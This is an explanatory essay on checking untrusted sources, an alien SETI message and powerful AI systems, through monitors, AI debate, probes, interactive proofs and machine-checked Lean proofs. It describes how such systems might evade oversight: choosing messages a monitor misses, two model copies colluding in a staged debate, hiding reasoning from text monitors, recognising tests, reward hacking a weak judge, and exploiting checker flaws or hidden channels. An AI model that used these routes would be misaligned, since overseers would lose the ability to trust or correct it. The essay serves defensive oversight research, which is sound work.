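Two copies of the same model would make mostly the same mistakes, so the second copy would change very little.

Developers often rate monitors, like watermark detectors, by how often they rank a random harmful text above a random harmless one. In this example, even with a score of 0.998, an average of about 2,000 harmless answers would rank above each harmful one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) adds that a detector with this score may have learned some other difference between the test examples, such as their layout, instead of identifying malicious content.

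### When the source chooses the message

A catch rate of 90% is an average over the messages in a test. Suppose the monitor always catches nine common kinds of harmful message but never catches a tenth, a recipe that becomes poisonous only when the patient takes another drug. The monitor will catch 90% of innocent mistakes if the source makes all ten kinds equally often. But a source that is trying to do harm and knows about the gap will send only the recipes the monitor misses, and the catch rate will be zero.

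This also changes what a reader can conclude when a message passes. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a message is harmful. If the monitor's usual error rates apply, that chance falls to about 1% once the message passes. But if a hostile source wrote the message to get past this monitor, passing is almost no evidence that the message is safe, so the chance stays at about 10%.

If the source can keep trying, it can get a harmful message past the monitor without knowing the monitor's weaknesses in advance. Even if the monitor had an independent 90% chance of catching each harmful message, at least one of ten would get through about 65% of the time. Operators should therefore avoid telling the source which messages the monitor blocked, and treat one confirmed attempt at harm as a reason to stop using the source.

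More testing and better training can close particular gaps. But *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some possible AI systems, no filter with much less computing power can catch everything harmful. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions.

### Asking a second source

A weak reader may do better with help from a second capable source that has a reason to expose the first one's mistakes. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed having two AI systems answer the same question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Because one system can win only if the other loses, each has a reason to point out the other's errors.

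In their example, someone asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge didn't think of the passport and doesn't have to compare every destination, because the two sides find the considerations that matter. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute.

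The same method can settle a question that would take the judge far too long to work out. Suppose Alice states how many primes are below 2<sup>40</sup>, which is about a trillion.

1. Alice also states how many primes lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The judge checks that the two numbers add up to her total.
2. If her total is wrong, at least one of these numbers must be wrong too. Bob says which.
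3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they continue in the same way.
4. After 40 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

The judge has done some addition and tested one number. Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle a much wider class of problems through debate than by checking one system's answer and supporting evidence. They describe this as an analogy, not a prediction about real AI systems.

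Debate depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Debate also needs evidence that neither side can fake. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing systems chose which pixels to reveal. The systems could choose misleading pixels but couldn't change them. A debate about the cancer molecule would also have to end in something the judge could check, such as the result of a test on cells.

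### Arguments too long to check

Bob can win the argument about primes because he can count them himself and knows which of Alice's numbers is false. In a harder case, he may know that her conclusion is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Suppose Alice gives a thousand-step argument that the molecule is safe, and one step is false. If Bob has to challenge a step at random, he has one chance in a thousand of picking the false one. Otherwise, the judge sees him attack a true statement, and he loses. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose spontaneously in early experiments with debate.

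*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes rules under which the honest side can win with a reasonable amount of computation even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge, whereas in the original version of debate they could go straight to the disputed part.

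Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the shorter form but changed who has to find the mistake.

1. The prover, Alice, divides her main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator, Bob, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process for that claim until they reach one that a person can judge.

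If Alice hides a mistake so well that neither she nor Bob can find it, Bob can still win by giving low probabilities to many of her claims, because she won't be able to show which are too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can do this on average with about as much computation as the prover uses.

The method also rejects some correct arguments, because it requires arguments to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not greatly change the probability of the conclusion. (A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.) Suppose the molecule is safe only if a hundred independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 99.9% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 90% chance. If each has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance, and few people could reliably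 tell 99% from 99.9%. A source with a real cure would have to find a more stable argument for it, such as one based on many separate tests, so that a few doubtful results wouldn't matter.

### When debate beats a single adviser

Early results depended on whether the debaters had evidence that the judge lacked. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that judges did better with debate than with one adviser when the debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included tasks where the judge could see everything and called part of its evidence for debate only weakly positive.

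In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when a critic helps. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems and defended its answers, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was right. In the debates, a second copy of the stronger model said whether it agreed with the answer and why. The researchers gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers when they scored the judges.

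| Stronger model and judge | Gain from adding a critic, in points | Judge did its own checking, adviser only | Judge did its own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on instructions | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
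| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

The percentages come from a review of correct verdicts. In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had almost no advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its remarks instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, particularly as the pairs that improved were also the most capable. But before relying on a critic, an operator could measure whether it has this advantage and whether the judge checks its remarks. The operator could also save effort by using a single critique, which helped as much as a full exchange of rebuttals.

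Debate can help human judges too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people to choose between a true and a false statement on unfamiliar scientific subjects, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The study had 507 participants across five versions of the experiment, and about half started with a mistaken belief. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser, who argued for the truth in some sessions and for the falsehood in others, left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The groups finished only about nine points apart because the debate group started lower. Guessing would have given 50%, so 58% accuracy is still too low to rely on when a message could lead someone to make a poisonous molecule.

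When the researchers assigned AI judges no beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4b from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges discuss a debate before deciding. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in seven-judge panels that mixed different models, but didn't help panels of seven copies of one model. This is another reason to use different models when several monitors screen the same message.

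The gap in ability also matters. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. For a given gap in ability, it succeeded most often in debate.

Debate may be more useful while developers are still training a system. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems and used a weaker judge model's verdicts as the reward. With no critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy reached 74.7% and held steady. Training with the correct answers reached 77.3%.

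That success depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits on length and speed also removed the AI models' lead in the persuasion experiments. But a short limit can keep the critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

### If the two sources cooperate

Kenton and colleagues used the same model as solver and critic, and made the two roles compete by giving each the reward the other failed to win. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warns that without such opposed rewards, debaters have a reason to cooperate, possibly at the expense of accuracy. Even opposed rewards don't protect the judge if the systems have other goals. Two copies of a system whose goal was to get people to make a dangerous molecule could stage a debate in which the critic raised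 only weak objections. The judge would then trust the molecule more than if there had been no critic.

Systems from different developers are less likely to share an aim, although they may have learned from similar data. Operators can also give the critic answers with known flaws and see whether it reports them, but a capable critic might recognise the test.

For an alien message, a second source would be hard to find. Even two signals from different stars might not be independent. In Turchin's scenario, a message that takes over one civilisation makes it transmit copies, so both signals could originate with the same attacker. People could use their own AI system as the critic, but it might be much less capable than the source. The proof about the honest estimator would then give little assurance, since it assumes that the estimator can match the prover's effort.

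Debate carries another risk even if both sides are honest about the question. Holland, Zhu and Xue point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) that debaters can often win with many true arguments, and can choose the ones that also influence the judge about something else. For example, a debater could prove that the molecule is safe using only evidence that makes one rival country look dangerous. In their mathematical model, the information a debater passes on this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, while the verdict stays correct. A debate therefore removes the protection of a short answer for the judge, though not for people who hear only the verdict.

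### Reading a model's internal activity

If the source is an AI system, its operators can examine its internal computations as well as its messages. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small program that learns to recognise patterns in these numbers, such as those that tend to appear when the model processes a false statement. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes research in which probes detected deceptive intent and high-stakes conversations, often earlier and with less computing power than programs that read only the text.

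A probe needs labelled training examples. Examples of a model's own lies are hard to find because somebody has to establish what the model believed. *Telling FIBS* (2026) therefore trained probes mainly on statements that were false whatever the model believed, and tested whether they could also detect sabotage and deception.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, went further and translated activations into ordinary language. One model describes the activations, and another tries to reconstruct them from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to contain information about the activations. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but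 didn't say so. Operators could use such descriptions to see when a source behaves well only because it recognises a test. However, the training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods.

Laboratories have reasons to want such tools. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a text monitor to read. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translated activations, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence. The same month, the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) described many monitoring techniques in general as new and their limits as poorly understood.

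Nobody can inspect the activations of an alien sender. If the message contained an AI and people ran it, they could record everything it computed, but the AI might not resemble a human-built model. They would also have no examples of its honest and dishonest answers to train a probe on.

### An antivirus for SETI

Turchin proposes postponing SETI until humanity has a powerful AI, which would then act as the monitor. He argues that a civilisation is most vulnerable between building radio telescopes and building its own AI, which he thinks may take only a few decades. Alexander Panov told Turchin that a postponement would not work and that a single, controlled international programme would have a better chance of enforcing strict rules. Turchin included, as an alternative, concentrating all SETI research in one centre.

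The comparison with antivirus software is optimistic because much of that software looks for features of known viruses, and nobody has a sample of a harmful alien message. The AI would instead have to understand the message well enough to predict its effects, which is hard if the source is more capable than the AI.

Still, delay helps more with an alien message than with an AI system's answers. A recorded message stays the same while the monitors improve, and its sender could not have tested it against monitors built centuries later. An AI system can learn about its monitors, and its successors will improve along with them. A laboratory could store the alien message unopened, screen it again every few years, and release a part only when several different monitors had passed it. For the cancer message, though, many patients could die during the delay, and like any quarantine, the delay would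 work only if everyone else with a copy also waited.

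## Can the reader accept only what can be checked?

For some claims, the source can send a certificate that the reader checks mechanically, without needing a monitor or even knowing who the source is.

In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2<sup>67</sup> − 1 is not a prime number. He multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, which is 2<sup>67</sup> − 1. Finding the two factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but anyone can confirm the result in a few minutes by repeating the multiplication, even if they don't trust Cole.

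The two factors are the certificate. Unlike SA-CUA's endorsement, a certificate also works for answers the reader could never have found.

Certificates can be easy to give for one answer and hard to give for the opposite one. Suppose a puzzle has 100 on-off switches and a long list of conditions that each mention three switches, such as "switch 4 is on, or switch 17 is off, or switch 60 is on". The question is whether any setting of the switches meets every condition, a problem computer scientists call 3-SAT. There are 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>, settings to try. If the source claims that one of them works, it can send that setting, and the reader can check it by going through the list once. If the source claims that none works, it has no equally simple certificate to send.

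### Freivalds's test

Sometimes the reader can check an answer without any extra material from the source. Suppose the source claims that *C* is the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, which are tables of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Each of the product's million entries combines a row of *A* with a column of *B*, which takes 1,000 multiplications, so repeating the calculation in the ordinary way would take a billion multiplications.

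In 1977, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a much faster check.

1. The reader tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a random list *r* of zeros and ones.
2. The reader multiplies *B* by *r*, and then multiplies *A* by the result.
3. The reader multiplies *C* by *r* and compares the two final lists.

Multiplying a matrix by a list takes a million multiplications, so the whole check takes about three million. If *C* is correct, the lists always match. If *C* has one wrong entry, say in column 7, the lists differ whenever the seventh coin toss gave a one, which is half the time. Several wrong entries in the same row may cancel out, but changing the coin toss for any one of their columns stops this, so the check misses the mistake for at most half of all possible lists.

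If the reader runs 20 checks, each with fresh coin tosses, a wrong answer passes all of them with probability at most 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576. The checks take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion.

This limit, unlike a monitor's catch rate, holds for every possible wrong answer, so a cleverer source cannot exceed it. But the source must not be able to predict the coin tosses, or it could choose errors that cancel out. An alien source would have sent its answer years before anyone tossed the coins. With an AI system, the reader should toss them only after receiving the answer.

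### Programs that carry a proof

Turing's result means that no checker can recognise every harmless program. In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), the computer scientist George Necula had the program's supplier do the hard part of the work. For the dose calculator in the cancer message, his method would work as follows.

1. The reader writes a safety policy. The program may read a patient's weight and age and write one number, and may not touch any other part of the computer's memory.
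2. The source sends the program together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The reader's software goes through the program and derives a logical formula whose truth would guarantee that the program obeys the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that the source's proof really proves this formula.

The reader doesn't have to understand the program or find the proof. If somebody alters the program on the way, the formula usually changes and the old proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy. Necula and his colleague Peter Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that decide which network data a computer should accept.

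A proof of this kind could rule out the buffer overflow that Leech's aliens tried to cause, and would remove much of the danger Hippke and Learned saw in running an alien decompression program. An AI system can read the reader's policy and write the proof, but an alien source has never seen the policy, so people would have to write the proof themselves. That is realistic for a short program but not for an artificial mind.

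### Questioning a liar

A reader who can ask questions can check far more, including the claim that no setting of the switches works. In an interactive proof, the reader asks unpredictable questions, and a lying source has to tell further lies to defend the original one.

A small puzzle shows how this works. It has two switches, *x* and *y*, with 1 for on and 0 for off, and it is solved when at least one switch is on. The formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 if a setting solves the puzzle and 0 if it doesn't, so adding up its values over the four settings gives the number of solutions, which is 3. Suppose the source claims that the number is 4.

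1. The reader asks for the total as a formula in *x* alone, with both positions of *y* already added up. The true formula is *x* + 1, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3 and would expose the lie. The source sends 2*x* + 1, whose values add up to 4.
2. The reader picks a random whole number below a million for *x*, say 5, although no switch has a position 5. The source's formula gives 11, where the true one would give 6. The source now has to defend the number 11.
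3. With *x* fixed at 5, the source has to send a formula in *y* whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. It sends *y* + 5.
4. The reader picks a random *y*, say 7, for which the source's formula gives 12. The reader then calculates *x* + *y* − *xy* = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, so a false formula agrees with the true one for at most one of the million numbers the reader might pick. The lie therefore has at most a one-in-a-million chance of surviving each round. Longer lists of conditions produce curves that can cross more often, so the reader picks from a larger range of numbers. A puzzle with 100 switches needs 100 rounds, and the reader never has to go through the 10<sup>30</sup> settings. If the source can defend the claim that the total is zero, it has shown that no setting works.

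Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed this way of checking totals. In 1990, the cryptographer Adi Shamir extended it to every problem a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. These include deciding whether the first player can force a win in many board games of limited length. The result is known as IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs and PSPACE for this class of problems. It holds even if the source has unlimited computing power and always lies. Unlike debate, the method needs no second source.

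This method needs a back-and-forth conversation, so it doesn't suit a signal from space. Each round with even the nearest star would take eight years, so the puzzle with 100 switches would take 800 years. The method also works only for questions with an exact mathematical form.

### The 3-SAT result of 2026

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. They conjectured that, for some fixed number *c* above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT with *n* switches needs at least about 2<sup>cn</sup> steps. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published refutations that their AI models had found. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the exponent in the number of steps OpenAI's method takes grows roughly like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*). This grows more slowly than *n*, so for large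 enough puzzles it falls below *cn*, however small *c* is.

Both companies also published proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. A Lean file contains definitions, a formal statement of the theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics.

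The kernel confirmed that the formal statements were true, but people still had to work out what they meant. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) describes several differences between the formal proofs and the papers. OpenAI's Lean proof covered a slightly slower method than its paper, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave running times for something closer to an ordinary computer. An outside programmer, Carlos Toledo, later reported machine checks that connected the two, though some steps were still in prose.

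Anthropic warns in its notes that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". It had used copies of the model that wrote the proof to compare the file with the paper, which is weak protection if that model is the untrusted source. It had also kept the file with the formal statement short so that a person could read it, and a volunteer, Totó Busnello, soon read both companies' statements. Szeider also checked OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that it correctly expressed the intended result, with the slower running time.

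Within two days, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted versions of the proof that gave up some speed to be easier to follow. Cook (2026) reports in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page elementary proof, written with extensive help from ChatGPT. This is encouraging for anyone with an untrusted source. Once a checker has confirmed a claim, people know that looking for a proof they understand is worth the effort, and if they find one, they can stop relying on the source's version.

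### Does the theorem mean what the reader thinks?

In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* (1998), the computer scientist Robert Pollack separated two easily confused questions: whether a proof follows the rules, and whether the theorem means what the reader thinks it means. A computer can settle the first, but a person has to settle the second by reading the theorem's statement and the definitions behind it.

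A true statement can mislead. Szeider calculated that OpenAI's method tries every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2<sup>131071</sup> switches and conditions, far more than the number of atoms in the visible universe (about 2<sup>266</sup>). The theorem is correct, but someone who took it to mean that computers could now solve these puzzles quickly would be wrong.

Definitions can also differ from what the reader expects. Lean's standard library defines any number divided by zero as zero, because this makes proofs simpler to write. If a formal statement about the cancer drug is that deaths divided by patients is less than 0.1%, a source could prove it for a trial with no patients, because zero divided by zero would equal zero.

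Sometimes the formal theorem is not the one people care about. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run several tests before they rely on AI-written Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the same essay counts about 38 of 290 papers with Lean code in which the code does not state the main theorem. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed would have wrongly believed that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers in Lean form, warns that people still need to check whether the formal statements match the originals.

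A hostile source could go further and define a new term that looks on screen exactly like the library's "RiemannHypothesis" but has a Greek omicron in place of the letter o and means 1 = 1. The kernel would rightly accept the proof, and the reader would see what looks like a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Pollack was also concerned about this, because the software that displays a formula is separate from the software that checks it.

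### Flaws in the checker

The checker may also have a flaw, and a source could find one much more easily than it could prove a hard theorem. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was about 13 million lines long. Anthropic reports that this took 11 days. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a false proof of the same theorem that is only a few lines long.

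The security firm had found a mistake in a Lean function that returns part of a text. When asked for a part at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version gave the whole original. The false proof used both results to show that an empty text equals a non-empty one. Anything follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean showed the proof as successfully checked.

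The false proof relied on an extra axiom, an assumption that Lean accepts without proof, and not on a flaw in the kernel. This axiom amounted to trusting the compiler, and a reader who asked Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen it. Lean's developers fixed the mistake within five days. But the firm found it while using an AI model to review code, and a hostile AI system could search for such mistakes without reporting them. Xena notes that Lean's kernel has also had a flaw. An alien source would have no better chance of guessing these flaws than Leech's aliens had of guessing the layout of a computer's memory.

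### How to check an untrusted proof

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written with Claude in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the equivalent paper at 60,000 pages, which Alpöge chose not to publish. People therefore had to check the proof without reading it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the steps they took, which would also suit a proof from a hostile source.

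1. The reader writes the statement in a separate file, using only definitions from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts have reviewed.
2. Someone compiles the source's files and exports the finished proof as inert data. Lean files can run programs while Lean compiles them, so this step belongs on an isolated, expendable computer.
3. A tool called comparator confirms that the exported proof proves exactly the reader's statement and uses only permitted axioms. The false omicron and the extra axiom would both fail here.
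4. Several independent checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, go through every step of the export. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, provided that standard set theory is sound.

The statement is about three lines long. In words, every point where the function equals zero has a real part of 1/2, except −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1. The point 1 is excluded because the function is undefined there in ordinary mathematics, but Lean requires a value, so Mathlib supplies an artificial one. A reader has to notice such details and trust the underlying definitions. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists 51,692 declarations in the exported file for this statement and four related ones.

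Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks to find the proof, and the fastest checker verified it in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a computer running 64 tasks at once. Every checker able to process the proof accepted it. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that Sutherland, an MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks, told reporters that nobody understood the proof but that it was the one he had the most confidence in.

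The exported proof fills about 62 gigabytes, nearly 500 times the length of the cancer message. If no person reads it, it can't persuade anyone, and any signal hidden in its wording has no effect. The checkers return a yes or no on whether it proves a statement the reader wrote. A payload in the proof could still exploit a flaw in how a checker reads files, so the reader should run each checker on its own isolated machine that outputs only the verdict. The proof can then be any length, whereas a limited-bandwidth channel would have blocked it.

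### Claims without a certificate

Most of what people want from the cancer message has no certificate. The source could prove that the dose calculator always gives a number within set limits or follows a particular formula, but it could not give the same kind of proof that the molecule won't damage a patient's liver. A mathematical proof about the liver would have to start from assumptions about how the liver works, and its conclusion would be no more reliable than those assumptions. If the source supplied them, it could leave out the reaction that causes the damage.

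Experiments can sometimes take the place of a proof. A laboratory can find out within days whether a molecule kills tumour cells in a dish, although finding that molecule among millions might have taken years. But the test measures only that effect. A drug that poisons people five years later would still pass, and testing directly for that harm would take five years.

Advice about policy is even harder to check. If the letter recommends sharing the drug with every government at once, people would have to agree on what counts as a good result, and then predict what a hundred governments would do.

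Even a program with a valid proof can do harm that the reader forgot to rule out. Suppose a hospital wants a program to sort patient records by age and requires a proof that each patient in the output is at least as old as the one before. A program that deletes every record meets this requirement. The hospital can add that the output must contain exactly the same records as the input, but the program may still put patients of the same age in any order. Ten such patients can appear in 3,628,800 orders, so their order can carry almost 22 bits of hidden information. In the earlier example, the limit on harm had already failed at 20 bits. The hospital could close this channel by requiring patients of the same age to appear in order of their record numbers, so that only one output is correct, but somebody has to think of each such gap before the source uses it.

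### Choosing which truths to prove

Like Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, a source that can prove only true things still chooses which ones to prove. It might send valid proofs of forty reassuring facts about the molecule and omit the one fact that matters.

The reader can choose which claims the source must prove and treat any it leaves unproved as false. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that such suspicion can force a seller to reveal everything. If buyers assume the worst about whatever a seller leaves out, the seller with the best goods will prove their quality. The seller with the next best will then do the same to avoid being taken for someone worse, and so on. The reasoning works only if the source could easily have proved the claim had it been true. A source can't prove that a molecule is safe for the liver even when it is, so the reader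 learns almost nothing from the missing proof.

A true claim can also be dangerous, and some of the cryptographic weaknesses that AI systems found in 2026 may be examples. Proving that such a claim is true increases the danger, because it removes doubt that could slow misuse. A hostile laboratory might waste years on a recipe for a disease if it didn't know whether the recipe worked.

### What an alien message could prove about itself

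An alien source can't respond to a list of claims, so it has to choose both the statements and the proofs. It would also have to teach its readers the logic it uses. They could then write their own checker for that logic or translate the proofs into Lean. The danger is in the definitions, because readers would learn what every symbol means from the source. If the source teaches a symbol through twenty examples of harmless substances, people might conclude that it means "safe", but all twenty might fit "safe for the first ten years" equally well. Misleading people this way is much harder with numbers, since they can test their understanding of a symbol for addition on as many sums as they like.

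The message could prove a lot about the source's abilities. Any civilisation with arithmetic can describe a number such as 2<sup>n</sup> − 1. If the message contained the factors of one that nobody on Earth could factor, its readers would know that the source had better methods or bigger computers. The source could also show that it wrote the message after a certain date by including precise measurements of a star's explosion that nobody could have predicted. Astronomers who had recorded the same explosion could compare the figures and work out when its light had reached the sender.

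None of this is evidence that the source is friendly, because a hostile civilisation with the same abilities could send any proof that a friendly one could. Nor is great effort evidence of friendliness. A message that took a century of computing to produce shows that the source wanted very much to have an effect, but a source that expected to gain a planet might make that effort more willingly than one that expected nothing in return. Effort separates friends from enemies only if it is more than the result is worth to an enemy, and people on Earth have no way to know how much effort either would make.

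Goodwill is also a fact about the sender, and a proof can only establish facts about what the message describes. The source might send what it says is the complete program for its own mind, with a proof that this program never tries to mislead anyone. Even if people could agree on a formal definition of misleading and the proof passed every checker, it would only show that the program met that definition of honesty. They would still have only the source's word that this program had written the message.

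## Who should be allowed to see the message?

A proof can show that a claim is true, but not that it is safe for everyone to know. Readers can try to limit any harm by controlling who receives the message. SETI researchers have agreed on nearly the opposite policy, which is to publish any signal once they have confirmed it.

### The declaration of 2026

The International Academy of Astronautics, an independent body based in Paris, adopted its first rules for the discovery of an alien signal in 1989. Its SETI committee drafted a supplement on sending replies in 1995 and adopted a streamlined version of the main rules in 2010. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest revision, which began in 2022. The Academy (2026) announced that more than 350 researchers had been involved. Garrett and colleagues invited roughly that many people to comment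 on a draft in August 2025, but only 30 answered the main questionnaire.

Under the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles* (2026), dated June 1, discoverers should first try to verify a signal, ideally with help from other organisations using different instruments. They don't have to disclose these efforts until they have confirmed the discovery. They should then report it promptly and openly to the public, other scientists and the UN Secretary-General, including any information content they have detected. They should store the data in at least two places, in a form that other scientists can use. Nobody should send a reply before international consultations have taken place.

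If astronomers received the cancer message, they would therefore publish the recipe, the dose calculator and the letter together. The academy asks for "precautionary protocols", but only in a sentence about protecting the evidence, which also asks for tamper-proof records. It has no rule on running a program or building a device that a message describes.

Garrett, who led the revision, told Cooper in January 2026 that the draft did not explicitly address the risk of harmful content, but its rules on archiving would reduce the risk indirectly. A tamper-proof archive would at least let people check that their copy was not a forgery made on Earth. But the archive must also be accessible, which would make a harmful program easier to obtain. The academy plans to add more guidelines, and in October Garrett proposed that some of them cover messages containing usable information, though he recommended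 no specific measures.

This gap seems odd given the rule about replies. A reply to a star 100 light-years away would take a century to arrive, but someone who ran an AI contained in the message could talk to the sender's representative the same day, without consulting anyone.

The declaration also has no legal force. In Cooper's *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* (2026), Garrett predicts that the discoverer will probably be an astronomer looking for something else. That person might not know the rules and might announce the signal on social media before anyone has checked it.

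### Proposals for restriction

Turchin criticised the 2010 rules for encouraging this kind of openness. He would let only the discoverers and a small group of trustees know exactly where a signal came from, and would not publish its full content. Anyone who knew the position and frequency of a strong enough signal could record it with a private dish one to three metres wide. These restrictions would support his bans on following a message's instructions and running its programs.

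If scientists found that a message was dangerous, Turchin would go further and have governments forbid people to download it again, post its contents or own equipment that could receive it. A special satellite would jam the signal. By contrast, the academy's policy is to seek international protection for the signal's frequency so that astronomers can keep listening. Radio jamming would not block a message sent by laser, and for a strong radio signal, the ban on equipment would cover ordinary radio telescopes.

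A milder proposal is to have experts review a candidate signal before anyone publishes it. But by the time the reviewers knew there was a message to review, several observatories would already know where to find it, because the discoverer has to tell them where to look before they can confirm the signal. Garrett points out that astronomers may recognise the content only gradually, finding first some structure, then a string of symbols and finally a meaning. A simple tone might turn out to have a much fainter message beside it.

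Reviewers could still examine what people later produce from the message, such as a decoded program or a translation of the letter. Decoding the simulated message in *A Sign in Space* took a year, and a panel could use a similar delay to look for danger. But the panel could review only the work that people chose to submit.

### Secrecy and rivalry

Even a small group finds it hard to keep a discovery secret. Garrett notes that news of the first gravitational-wave detection leaked before publication. BLC-1, a candidate signal that turned out to be radio interference from Earth, appeared in a newspaper before it appeared in a scientific journal. If the signal repeated, a leak of its position would be enough for others to receive the message themselves.

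Keeping the message secret may be worse than sharing it openly if part of the secret leaks. Turchin imagines the world learning that one country has received a message from the Andromeda galaxy. Other countries rush to build telescopes because they fear missing a strategic advantage. They cannot tell whether the first country will run the program in the message, even if it swears not to.

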